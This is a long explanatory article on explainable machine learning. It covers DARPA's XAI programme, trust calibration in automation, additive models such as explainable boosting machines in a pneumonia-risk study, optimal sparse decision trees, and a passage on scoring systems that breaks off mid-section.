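# Explainable machine learning that stays accurate, and whether explanations help people trust and manage it appropriately

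## The aim, its origin and the basic terms

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to give people usable reasons for what an AI system does. Most current AI systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The model is then applied to cases it has not seen. Its learning performance is how well it handles these new cases, which researchers usually measure as accuracy. A large model can contain many millions of these numbers, and an engineer may inspect every one without finding out why the model flagged one photograph and not another.

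In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on this problem. In that call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA traced the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI systems drew logical inferences over symbols that a person could more or less read, and designers could build explanations from the trace of those steps. But these systems were expensive to build and too brittle for real conditions. AI succeeded with learned models, which form their own internal representations of the world that people find hard to read.

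DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave the programme two aims. The first was to create learning techniques that "produce more explainable models, while maintaining a high level of learning performance". The second was to help the people who work with these models "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners.

The aim requires models to keep "a high level" of accuracy but sets no threshold. This allows some loss, and DARPA's call welcomed interpretable techniques "even if their performance is less than optimal". Researchers can check accuracy on held-out data without users, but only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them understand, appropriately trust and manage a system. Even a perfectly readable model may leave its users no better at judging it. Understanding a system means knowing why it gave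 a particular output and where it tends to fail. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, so that users follow the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Managing a system means deciding when to use it, supervising it and, ideally, correcting it.

### The programme and its test areas

DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the site of the programme's software toolkit, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme's manager briefed prospective bidders the day after the call for proposals appeared. In the slides for that briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected eight to twelve development teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. He also listed the questions a user might ask an AI system: why it did that, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when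 to trust it and how to correct an error.

Each of the eleven development teams had to build an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's independent evaluator.

DARPA chose two test areas, each pairing a kind of machine learning with a military job. In data analysis, a model learns to classify events in large collections of video, images and other data, and an intelligence analyst decides which of the events it flags deserve further work. Such systems raise many false alarms, and their models become less accurate as the data change, so the analyst has to sort sound recommendations from poor ones. In autonomy, a model learns to carry out simulated missions, for instance with a drone, through reinforcement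 learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. An operator reviews what it did and decides which future missions to assign to it. Because the analyst judges one recommendation at a time, while the operator must predict behaviour in conditions that the designers may never have tried, an explanation that helps one may be of little use to the other.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) sets out four conditions for the experiments. In three, users would work with the explainable system while it gave full explanations, partial explanations or none. In the fourth, the control, they would use a state-of-the-art system that gives no explanations. Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the explainable system with the control can show whether a team ended up with a weaker model by making it explainable.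 The programme's psychologists wrote in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) that they wanted any evaluation to detect this.

In a second phase, the 2016 plan also had all the teams work on common problems that the evaluator would define. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator". To the extent that teams kept their own problems, their results can't be placed in a single ranking.

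### The chart and the three strategies

DARPA assumed from the start that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and illustrated this with a chart that other researchers have argued over since. The chart plots learning performance against explainability. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has the highest performance and the lowest explainability on the chart. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a sequence of simple questions, have the lowest performance and the highest explainability. Other families, such as random forests (many trees that vote) and graphical models (networks of linked probabilities), lie in between. The programme aimed to find techniques that make models more explainable while keeping performance high.

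The chart is best read as the programme's starting hypothesis, because nobody measured the positions on it. Gunning's slides label the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha used the same word for the whole graph. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that no data had generated the figure and that neither axis has a scale. She asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Researchers still dispute whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents the two as generally opposed, while *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off.

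DARPA named three strategies for making models explainable while keeping them accurate. One of them, *deep explanation*, modifies or extends a neural network. Engineers can choose the training data, the layers or the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) so that the network learns features a person can name. The team at Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could justify the label "bicycle" by pointing to both. Engineers can also train a second network to write explanations in words, without identifying which features the original network uses.

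The *interpretable models* strategy is to learn a readable structure from the start. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, models of cause and effect, and stochastic grammars. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules learned from data. A stochastic grammar describes a scene or an activity as parts that combine according to probabilistic rules.

*Model induction* treats the trained model as a black box, feeding it inputs, observing the outputs and inferring a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. DARPA's example was a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. Because such methods need no access to the model's insides, they apply to almost any system. Under the same heading, DARPA suggested that story generation might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A weakness of this approach is that such explanations can be false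 even when they are plausible.

The three strategies rest on a simpler distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. A person can read the working parts of an interpretable model, so no second model is needed to explain it. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training and leaves the model unchanged. Model induction produces post-hoc explanations. In deep explanation, training a network to use nameable features brings it closer to being interpretable, while attaching a caption-writing network to a finished classifier produces post-hoc explanations.

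Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations differ in practice in their fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Rudin argues that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be faithful everywhere, because a perfect copy of the model's behaviour would make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how it computes them. Her example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both factors correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could use race to reproduce most of the predictions and wrongly give a defendant's race as the reason for his score. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or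 "trends". Her argument that perfect fidelity is impossible applies to explanations that stand in for a whole model. An explanation of a single decision can in principle be faithful without replacing the model, and whether a given method achieves this is an empirical question.

### From explanation to appropriate use

The psychology team gave the programme a model of how explanation is supposed to work. An explanation should shape the user's mental model, which should then affect task performance and lead to appropriate trust, and these should lead to appropriate use. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a separate kind of measurement for each stage.

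An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish an explanation's goodness from users' satisfaction with it. Independent researchers judge goodness in advance, using a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. Satisfaction is the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system, which they rate on a scale after working with the explanation. To test the scale, the team had eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Explanations that experts had written to be good averaged 42.75 points, while deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and partly incorrect, averaged 30. The difference was large but only marginally significant because the group was so small. At most, it indicates that people give conspicuously poor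 explanations lower ratings, and it does not show whether satisfied users understood the system.

The next link is the mental model, the user's own picture of how the system works and where it fails. A researcher can test it by asking the user to predict what the system will do with a new case, or to say where it is weak. A user may score high on satisfaction but low on this test if a fluent explanation has given them a false picture of the system.

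A better mental model should then improve task performance, which is how well the user does the job the system supports. An analyst who knows that a video classifier confuses loading with unloading can check those cases and let the others pass. The same knowledge should also shape the analyst's trust. In the diagram that Gunning and Aha reproduce, a user may begin with plain trust or mistrust, which gives way to appropriate trust and reliance as the mental model improves. The user then uses the system appropriately, handing over the tasks it does well and keeping the rest.

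Hoffman and colleagues proposed this chain as a hypothesis, and the programme's publications order its links differently. In their 2018 account, performance and appropriate trust both result from the mental model. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, better mental models and better performance together produce appropriate trust. The difference affects how to interpret experiments, because if trust depends partly on seeing the joint work go well, a short study may end before trust has adjusted. In either ordering, success at an early link does not guarantee success at a later one, so a study that measures nothing beyond satisfaction does not test DARPA's aim.

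### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for the later links comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and much of it predates modern machine learning. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation. *Use* is when an operator voluntarily switches an automated function on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead operators to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for what happens to the people left in it. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, likewise equates misuse with over-reliance and disuse with under-use.

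Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When faults are rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a warning system catches every fault but also goes off on 1 per cent of healthy flights. In a thousand flights it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. A pilot who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually ignore a real alarm. Designers cause this problem when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

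*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, here a machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload and self-confidence also matter. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not engage it, because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

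A driver using a satellite navigation device in an unfamiliar town illustrates these terms. Her expectation that the device will get her to the hotel is trust, and following its instruction to turn left is reliance. She over-relies on the device if she follows it when it is wrong, for example towards a closed bridge because its map is out of date. She under-relies on it if she rejects it when it is right, for example by ignoring a correct detour and getting stuck in a traffic jam. Lee and See report more serious cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system, which took the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

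Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities *calibration*. A person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities, and distrusts it when their trust falls short of them. They add two finer measures. *Resolution* is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. The driver's trust has poor resolution if she trusts the device almost equally on motorways, where it is nearly always right, and in the old town, where it is often wrong. *Functional specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions, as when she believes the device's directions but doubts its arrival times.

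Calibrating trust to a system's average accuracy is useful but not enough. A driver who knows only that her navigation device is right 95 times in 100 will do best to follow it every time, including the five times it is wrong. To do better, she needs a sign that a particular instruction may be wrong, such as a note that the map of this district is six years old. DARPA wanted explanations to provide such signs, and later researchers have proposed formulas for measuring how well they do so. An explanation that simply made the driver trust every instruction more would help her when the device was right but hurt her when it was wrong. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), by the programme's psychologists, likewise concludes that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified.

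### The managers' retrospective

Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek reviewed the completed programme in *DARPA's explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) program: A retrospective* (*Applied AI Letters*, 2021). About 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies. The managers concluded that there is no universal solution to explainability, which fits the different needs of the analyst and the operator for information.

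They also reported that a computational model of explanation had proved infeasible. The 2016 call had asked the psychology team to deliver one after 24 months and to show each year that it could predict how well the developers' explanations would perform. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 already listed a "theoretical model" instead. Without a predictive model, a designer cannot calculate in advance whether an explanation will help its users and has to test it on them.

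On accuracy, the managers claimed that explainability can sometimes improve a system's performance. This is a notable departure from the "inherent tension" of 2016 because it comes from the agency that drew the chart. The claim doesn't specify which models and tasks benefit, so that has to be determined separately for each family of methods.

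## Additive models that show each feature's effect as a curve

Readable models are easiest to learn from tables, because the columns already have meanings. Each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature, such as age or temperature. A generalized additive model (GAM) has a separate curve for each feature. To make a prediction, a program reads one number off each curve and adds them up. Hastie and Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s. Newer versions learn their curves with the same techniques as many black-box models, so they are a good test of whether a readable model has to be less accurate.

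### The formula

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used additive models that also have terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome is y, for example 1 if a patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. E[y] is its expected value, in this example the probability of death. The link function g converts that probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. For probabilities, this is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which can take any value, so every sum of contributions corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The baseline b is the same for every case. The function fᵢ, called a shape function, turns xᵢ, the value of feature i, into a contribution, and fᵢⱼ does the same for the values of features i and j together. Caruana and colleagues shift every function so that its contributions average zero over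 the training data. A positive contribution therefore raises the predicted risk relative to the baseline, and a negative one lowers it.

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every fᵢ is a straight line and there are no terms for pairs of features. A straight line can show that risk rises with age, but not that it stays flat until 50 and climbs steeply after 66. Caruana and colleagues found roughly that curve for deaths from pneumonia.

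A heat map shows a pair term as a grid, with colours giving the contribution of each combination of the two features' values. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer cannot show this, because they would add the same amount for cancer at every age.

The curves and heat maps show every part of the formula, so they explain exactly what the model computes.

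### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released the first implementation of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), now one of the most widely tested additive models. An EBM uses gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. It restricts each tree to one feature so that each feature's contribution can be identified. In ordinary boosting, a tree can use any mixture of features, which makes it hard to tell what one feature contributes after a thousand trees.

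*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, a 2021 paper on a privacy-protecting version of the method, describes how to train the model. The algorithm first sorts each feature's values into bins, which leaves fewer places where a tree could split the data. It then grows a shallow tree on the first feature and adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to the model. This fraction is called the learning rate. The result is a first, nearly flat version of the feature's curve. The algorithm does the same for each of the other features, then starts again with the first. For the best accuracy, Nori and colleagues recommended a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 passes through the features. They also recommended bagging, which means training many copies of the model on random resamples of the data and averaging them. The spread between the copies gives each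 curve its error bars.

The rotation and the low learning rate matter most when two features contain much the same information. Suppose a hospital records temperature in the morning and again in the evening. If the first tree made its full correction using the morning reading, there would be little left to correct using the evening reading, and the evening curve would be almost flat. Tiny alternating steps spread the effect across both readings, so the order of the columns no longer matters.

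In its last step, the algorithm searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that jointly explain some of them, ranks the pairs and keeps the best. Caruana and colleagues chose how many pairs to keep by testing different numbers on held-out data, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs among their 46 features. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes drawing the pairs from large pretrained models.

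After training, the many trees for each feature collapse into a lookup table with one contribution per bin. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes training one feature at a time as computationally intensive. Prediction is very fast because it takes only lookups and additions.

### A prediction worked by hand

This simplified example uses published values from the pneumonia model. About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a baseline of −2.2 in log-odds. For an 86-year-old man, age adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If his other contributions cancel out, the sum is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which converts to a probability of death of 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30 per cent. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age contributes −0.27, so the sum is −1.47 and the probability is about 19 per cent. The difference of 0.62 between the two sums comes entirely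 from age.

Each extra point of contribution multiplies the odds by about 2.7 rather than adding a percentage point to the probability, so the change in probability depends on the patient's starting risk. For an average patient in this example, an extra point raises the probability of death from 10 to 23 per cent, but for someone at very low risk it may raise it only from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent.

### The pneumonia study

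In the mid-1990s a large American project compared learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reused one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and describes each with 46 features from their history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They repeated the comparison on a newer and much larger dataset, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of going home. It has 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 features.

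They measured accuracy by AUC. For pneumonia, this is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
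| GAM, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on pneumonia and practically tied with boosting on readmission. On pneumonia, it beat logistic regression by only 0.014, and most of that lead seems to come from the shape of its curves. Medical experts had cut continuous features such as age into ranges for logistic regression, and when the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The table omits the neural network from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so the additive model may not have been the most accurate model built for those data.

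The 1990s team had decided against using that neural network on patients after another method, which learned readable rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

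The additive model also learned the pattern, and its asthma graph shows it. A developer can delete the asthma term or redraw its curve. The researchers already knew about asthma, so finding it again is weak evidence that curves expose unknown problems. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are better evidence, because they also showed lower risk, probably for similar reasons, and the earlier project had missed them. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the rule-learning system had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody had a reason to look for a problem there.

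Another curve, for heart rate, exposed a quirk in the records. The heart rate was 0 for 91 per cent of patients, and there were no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as 0. A hospital that fed this model real readings from a monitor would be giving it values that were absent from its training data.

Accuracy on held-out data cannot reveal the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk scores better on such a test. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, whereas a doctor is deciding what care to give. In the 2015 study, the researchers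 read the curves themselves and did not test whether doctors would notice a misleading curve or make better decisions after seeing one.

### Accuracy against current models

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the trees with neural networks. Each feature gets its own small network, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. Because each network takes only one feature as input, a plot of its output against that feature shows everything the network does. These models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing GAMs. They are more flexible than those GAMs; for example, one model can learn to predict several related outcomes at once.

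The developers of these methods ran most of the early comparisons. In 2019, Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on five datasets. The EBM's AUC ranged from 0.006 lower than XGBoost's to 0.046 higher. The largest lead was on a dataset of only 303 heart patients, and every model ran with its default settings, which may suit some models better than others.

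In a broader comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven additive models against seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 runs to tune the models' settings. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This rules out the view that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a black box could still be more accurate on particular datasets.

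*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, 216 datasets, but compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it does not measure the gap between them and black boxes. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a quantity, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, did best, and linear models did worst. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, the EBM was only slightly ahead, and most of the other methods performed too similarly to rank reliably. An EBM is therefore a strong first choice among readable models, especially for predicting quantities.

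Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared the EBM with current black boxes in a benchmark called *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, and ran 16 models on them, including the EBM, boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained models for tables. The top four places on the main leaderboard went to two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two boosted-tree programs (LightGBM and CatBoost). These results came from ensembles, each combining many differently tuned versions of one model. An ensemble of different kinds of model did better still, but it is even harder to interpret than its members.

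Pretrained models for tables are a newer competitor to additive models. Such a model has already learned from many other tables, and it can take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the missing labels without further training. On the 33 TabArena datasets small enough for it, with at most 10,000 training rows, a pretrained model called TabPFNv2 beat the alternatives by a large margin. This matters because *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) judges additive models most competitive with neural networks on small datasets.

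TabArena's main ranking does not show how much accuracy a user would sacrifice by choosing a lower-ranked model. Erickson and colleagues rank models by Elo, a chess rating system based on how often one player beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss, whatever the margins. A model that lost to another by 0.001 on every dataset would get the same rating against it as one that lost by 0.1, although a hospital might accept the smaller loss to get a readable model. The benchmark's tests also found no statistically significant difference among the leading models, which always included at least one boosted-tree program and one neural network. This partly supports the claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most algorithms are about equally accurate on tables, although TabPFNv2's lead on small datasets counts against it. On present evidence, choosing an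 additive model for a table often loses little accuracy, but anyone with a small table would do well to test a pretrained model on it before assuming that there is no loss.

### Where the method breaks

Correlated features make single curves misleading even when the model predicts well. One patient in the readmission study had a 93 per cent predicted probability of return. The four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient stays ever (0.31 points), in the last twelve months (0.30), in the last six (0.28) and in the last three (0.21). All four features describe the same history of frequent admissions, and together they added 1.1 points, which tripled the odds. Someone who looked at only one of these curves would conclude that frequent admissions matter much less than they do. If the developers dropped one of the counts and retrained the model, the other three curves would change.

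The readmission model has 4,456 terms, and no doctor will look through that many graphs. Caruana and colleagues therefore sorted the terms by their contribution to the individual patient's risk and displayed the top six. For the same patient, these six add up to 1.5 points, but getting from the baseline to 93 per cent takes about 4.8, so more than two thirds of the increase came from terms that were not displayed. The full list is still exact, and the researchers report that often fewer than a hundred terms are relevant to a patient, but a short extract from the list is only a partial explanation.

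The formula cannot represent interactions among three or more features. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of three switches is on, and all eight settings are equally common. Someone who knows the position of one or two switches still has only a 50 per cent chance of guessing whether the alarm is sounding. Every curve and heat map would therefore be flat, and the additive model would be right only half the time, while a decision tree that checks all three switches would always be right. Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* likewise finds that the readability of GAMs comes with lower accuracy on data dominated by such interactions. Adding terms for triples would not help much, because 46 features form 15,180 possible triples and a two-dimensional heat map cannot show a third feature.

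Raw images and text consist largely of such interactions. The brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing, because an object can appear anywhere and its shape depends on many pixels. In text, the effect of "not" depends on the words around it and their order. Erickson and colleagues left datasets derived from images and text out of TabArena, so its results do not apply to them. An additive model can still work on such data if another method first converts them into meaningful columns, but the model's explanation does not cover that conversion.

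The last problem is that people may read the curves as showing causes. In the pneumonia data, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the earlier jump may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. But they also say that such details may come from overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training data) or from variables that nobody recorded. The curves describe the model exactly, but the model describes what happened to patients under the care they received. To decide whether an asthmatic can safely stay at home, a doctor needs to know what happens to asthmatics without intensive care, and few of the asthmatics in the data had gone without it.

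## Small decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems

Even an exact model can be too large to read, as the additive model for hospital readmission was. Another line of research looks for the most accurate model that fits on a sheet of paper. The model may be a *decision tree*, whose endpoints, called leaves, hold the predictions; a *rule list*, in which the first if-then rule that applies determines the prediction; or a *scoring system*, which adds up points for a few facts.

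The number of leaves is a crude measure of a tree's readability, but user studies give it some support. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. In one, people also rated deep trees as more interpretable than shallow trees with the same number of leaves.

A tree can represent interactions that an additive model cannot, but it may need many leaves. The odd-number alarm needs 8 leaves with three switches and 1,024 with ten. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes decision diagrams, whose branches can rejoin, as a more compact way to represent such patterns.

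### The penalty for size

To balance accuracy against size, a program looks for the tree with the lowest score on this formula:

R = error + λ × number of leaves

The error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each leaf. For a rule list, the penalty applies to each rule instead. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1 per cent of the training cases.

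Suppose one tree has 4 leaves and a 10 per cent error, and another has 12 leaves and a 7 per cent error.

| Price per leaf | 4 leaves, 10% error | 12 leaves, 7% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19 |
| 0.002 | 0.10 + 0.008 = 0.108 | 0.07 + 0.024 = 0.094 |

The small tree scores better at the higher penalty per leaf, and the large one scores better at the lower penalty. They tie at 0.00375, where the total penalty for the large tree's eight extra leaves equals the reduction in error. Someone has to choose the penalty, because the data don't determine how much a smaller tree is worth to its users. A tree is therefore "optimal" only for a particular penalty, set of training cases and list of permitted questions. Another tree may still be more accurate on new cases.

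### How a search proves that a model is optimal

Decision trees are usually grown greedily. CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, picks the question that best separates the outcomes at that point, splits the cases and repeats the process in each group. It never checks whether a less promising first question would have led to a better tree. In the alarm example, no single switch helps predict the alarm, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing any of them first. *Interpretable Machine Learning* compares two trees for Monk 2, a classic test dataset, and the CART tree has 16 leaves while the optimal tree has 9. Babbar and colleagues cite an accuracy gap between greedy and optimal trees that averages 1 to 2 percentage points and reaches 10 on some datasets.

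Checking every possible tree is impractical even for small problems. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4, according to a count cited in *ArborEnum* (2026). A computer checking a billion per second would need more than 260 years. The *branch and bound* technique avoids most of this work by proving that whole groups of trees cannot contain the best one.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, applied branch and bound to rule lists in a program called CORELS. It builds lists one rule at a time and stores the best score of any complete list so far. A list's score is its error rate plus a penalty for each rule, so lower is better. Suppose the best score is 0.14, the penalty is 0.01 per rule, and the first two rules of an unfinished list already misclassify 13 per cent of all cases. Any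 list that begins with these rules must score at least 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.15, because later rules apply only to the cases that the first two leave over, so they cannot correct earlier mistakes, and each one adds to the penalty. The program can therefore discard every list that begins this way without evaluating any of them.

Other bounds shorten the search further. A rule that decides fewer than 1 per cent of the cases cannot reduce the error enough to offset a penalty of 0.01. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, the program extends only the better one. If two people have identical records but different outcomes, every model must get one of them wrong, which sets a minimum error.

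The search ends when CORELS has evaluated or excluded every list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal. Most of the running time goes into this proof. On records of police searches in New York, with a penalty of 0.01 per rule, CORELS found the best list in about 0.008 seconds but took 70 seconds to rule out the rest. With a lower penalty of 0.0025, which makes longer lists worth considering, the full search took about 1,600 seconds.

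Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, extended this approach to trees with a program called GOSDT. Once a question has split the cases into two groups, the best subtree for one group does not depend on the other, so the program can solve the two problems separately. It identifies each problem by the cases in it. If asking about diabetes and then age leads to the same patients as asking about age and then diabetes, the program solves that problem only once. It also keeps a lower and an upper limit on the best score each problem can reach. If the best score possible after one question is worse than a score already achievable after another, it drops the first question.

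Numerical features make the search much larger, because a tree could split the cases between any two neighbouring values. Some earlier programs skipped splits between neighbouring values with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues built a dataset on which this shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent.

### Faster searches

*Interpretable Machine Learning* estimated that exact methods in 2021 could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Researchers have since made the search faster, sometimes by giving up the proof that the result is optimal. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), McTavish, Zhong and colleagues used a boosted-tree model to guess which splits and bounds were worth trying. On recidivism and credit data, their version of GOSDT was about as accurate as a commercial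 optimal-tree program and generally faster.

The SPLIT algorithm of Babbar and colleagues searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses greedily near the leaves. The first question affects every case, so a poor choice there does more harm than one near the leaves. Most of the possible trees differ only in their lower levels, so choosing greedily there shortens the search. After choosing the upper questions, SPLIT can replace the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and a still greedier variant about 1, with similar results on test data. SPLIT does not prove that its tree is the best, but its training score is never worse than that of a fully greedy tree built under the same limits.

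ConTree still proves that its trees are optimal, and it works directly with numerical features. In *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025), ConTree's pruning rules removed 99.6 per cent of the search steps on average. Its depth-three trees were 5 per cent more accurate than CART's on new data, but only 0.7 per cent more accurate than optimal trees with coarse thresholds. Most of the gain over CART therefore seems to come from optimizing the whole tree rather than from finer thresholds.

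Each program for finding optimal decision trees combined several improvements, so it was hard to tell which of them mattered. In *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) put 18 search strategies into one program and compared them. The best strategy found good trees earlier in the search than existing methods did when predicting categories, and it was more than ten times faster when predicting quantities.

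### Scoring systems

Medicine, criminal justice and lending use scoring systems, which people can often calculate without a computer. For example, a hypothetical score for the risk of rearrest might start at −2, add 1 point for being under 25 and add 2 points for having more than three previous offences. If the total is in log-odds, a 22-year-old with five previous offences scores 1, which means a 73 per cent risk. A 40-year-old with no previous offences scores −2, which means a 12 per cent risk.

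A common way to build a score is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients to whole numbers, but rounding can introduce large errors. Suppose five symptoms each have a coefficient of 0.4. Rounding turns all five into 0, so a patient with every symptom gets the same score as a patient with none, although their log-odds differ by 2 in the original regression.

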